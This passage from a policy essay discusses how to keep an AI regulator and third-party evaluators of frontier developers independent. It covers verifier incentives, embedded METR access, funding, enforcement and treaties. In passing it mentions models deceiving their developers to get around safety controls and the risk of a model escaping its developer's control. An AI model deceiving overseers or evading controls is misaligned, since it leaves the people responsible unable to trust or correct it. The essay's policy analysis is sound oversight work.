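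But somebody has to judge whether a company has passed the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report said the factor might plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If a law had set its threshold at two, whether Anthropic had passed it would have depended on who did the calculation.

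### Who checks the companies?

Officials with their own technical skills depend less on companies' explanations. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. The money would pay for 210 specialists at $400,000 each, and is slightly more than AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. However, Congress could cut the funding in any year, and frontier developers could hire the best specialists away.

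Even a well-staffed agency needs to know what happens inside the companies. Under the July bill, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers would have to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceived its developer to get around safety controls. If a company hides such an incident, an employee may be the only person willing to reveal it, but ARI complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

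The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which could inspect their unredacted records at any time. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his own proposal, welcomed this as the start of a competitive market in verification. Competition might well produce better tests, but each developer would choose its own verifier, so verifiers would have a reason to be lenient to keep their clients.

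There is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when they don't depend on the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

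The same method would be harder to use for AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but nobody can easily check an estimate of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. There are also few qualified evaluators to assign.

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Two important details in any final version will be who assigns a verifier to each developer and whether officials can order a developer to correct a fault without first declaring an emergency.

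In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given evaluators access. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees, with less access for other organisations | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
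| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's control | Can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still limit what readers learn from them. When METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, the public got "the verdict without the evidence", in Brinsa's words. Anthropic may have had good reason to hide details that would help competitors, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement.

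Amodei compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees.

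A law could make evaluators' access to AI companies permanent, but evaluators could still grow too close to the companies they assess. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often deferred too much to the banks, even though they had legal authority. Rotating evaluators between companies would help if there were enough evaluators.

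### Keeping an agency independent

Companies that cannot get a law repealed may try to get funding cut for the agency that enforces it. To prevent this, Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. Callander cites the bureau as an agency that should have existed before the financial crisis.

This protection has proved limited. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work. That July, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve, in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. Such bills need only a simple majority, so the 60-vote rule that Callander relies on did not prevent this cut.

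Fees on the industry are another source of money, but they can give companies more influence. The US Food and Drug Administration negotiates its fees and performance targets with drug companies every five years. An AI law could avoid such negotiations by setting fees with a formula, such as a fixed charge per unit of computing power used in training.

Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to join. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they supervised. A long ban could deter specialists from joining an AI agency if it kept them from returning to their profession. The danger may also be smaller than it seems, since Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their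 skill.

If an agency does nothing, private lawsuits can enforce the law in its place. The 1970 Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, as well as the Environmental Protection Agency if it neglects a duty. In 1976 an environmental group used this right to make the agency list lead as an air pollutant. People suing over AI would have more trouble, because federal courts require a concrete injury and a small chance of a future catastrophe may not count as one. Companies could also face many weak lawsuits.

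In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed bringing public interest groups into enforcement, an arrangement they called tripartism. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to sue as the regulator. This would make it hard for the regulator to strike a secret deal with a company. Other groups could compete for the role, so a company would gain little by winning over the group that currently holds it.

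Workplace safety law has a similar arrangement in the Australian state of Victoria, where elected safety representatives can issue a notice requiring an employer to fix a hazard, and an inspector can confirm or cancel the notice. Deciding who should represent the public at a frontier developer would be harder. Safety groups depend on a few donors, some linked to Anthropic. Every additional person with access to confidential material also makes a leak more likely.

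Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that regulators need penalties of increasing severity. A threat to shut down a company over a minor fault is hard to believe, so an agency with no smaller penalty may do nothing. An order to correct a particular fault would give an agency that regulates AI a step between fining a company and suspending its model.

### More than one level of government

Companies have to lobby harder when no single authority decides everything. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general enforce federal rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", in the words of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The July bill kept this idea, so a company that persuaded the Justice Department not to sue could still face enforcement by a state that had joined the scheme.

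If the federal rule is weak, shared enforcement does not help, but making the rule a floor does, as long as some states are willing to risk losing investment by passing stricter laws.

Ballot initiatives let voters bypass legislators. In California, legislators cannot change a law passed by voters unless the initiative allows it, so late amendments like those to SB 53 would be much harder to make. The threat of an initiative can also push legislators to act. In 2018 the campaigner Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a privacy initiative after legislators agreed to pass a privacy law.

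But companies can use initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a successful California initiative to keep their drivers from being classified as employees. Legislators need a seven-eighths majority to amend it, which makes it unusually hard to reverse. Initiatives are also better suited to simple questions, such as whether to allow a data centre, than to technical rules for frontier models.

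Treaties bind governments that might otherwise weaken their rules to attract companies. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote of the member countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without another ratification. An AI treaty with the same clause could lower its limit on training without giving companies a new chance to lobby each legislature. But the US Senate might refuse to ratify a treaty that members could tighten without its consent, and a later president could still withdraw.

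### Making restraint easier for companies to accept

Governments can also reduce companies' reasons to resist by compensating them for their losses. Australia paid owners for about 650,000 guns after it banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1996. Compensation is practical when the loss is limited and easy to price. If a halt cut an AI developer's value by $400 billion, taxpayers might reasonably object to paying that much to some of the world's richest investors.

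IFP's version of pacing would need much less public money because companies could earn more from serving customers, though probably not enough to replace all the growth they expected from better models.

Treating rivals equally costs the government even less, since a developer that slows down along with its competitors does not fall behind them. But a rule must cover internal use as well as public release, or a developer could gain an advantage by using its best model privately. Foreign developers are harder to cover, which is one reason industries that accepted restraint have often wanted it to apply abroad.

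### Could a protected regulator be misused?

A regulator that companies cannot easily influence may be just as hard for voters to influence. Secure funding and legal limits on interference protect it from elected officials as well as lobbyists. If the regulator makes a serious mistake, or favours one developer over another, the public has few ways to correct this. A president who controlled the regulator could use its powers to suspend the models of companies that had criticised the government. Ball notes that people of very different political views think nobody should have absolute control over AI, and says governance should aim for only "a modicum of order".

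The July bill has several protections against misuse. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give written reasons for each suspension and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Courts could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, although an administration that wanted to punish a developer could claim a different reason.

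Each of these protections also gives a developer another way to resist a justified order. A reasonable compromise is to protect the people who establish the facts more strongly than the people who decide what to do about them. An evaluator with secure funding and access can do little damage alone, but an official who can stop a company's main product should answer to courts and elected politicians.

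IFP offers five criteria for policies that governments should adopt while the risks of automated AI research are still uncertain. Such policies should:

- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
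- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Public technical staff and disclosure duties meet these criteria easily. Licensing meets the last one less easily, because officials could use licences to protect favoured companies. A halt would fail the third, since it would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small. The criteria therefore suit preparation better than strict restraint. A government that followed them could be ready to stop AI development, but would need much stronger evidence of danger before doing so.
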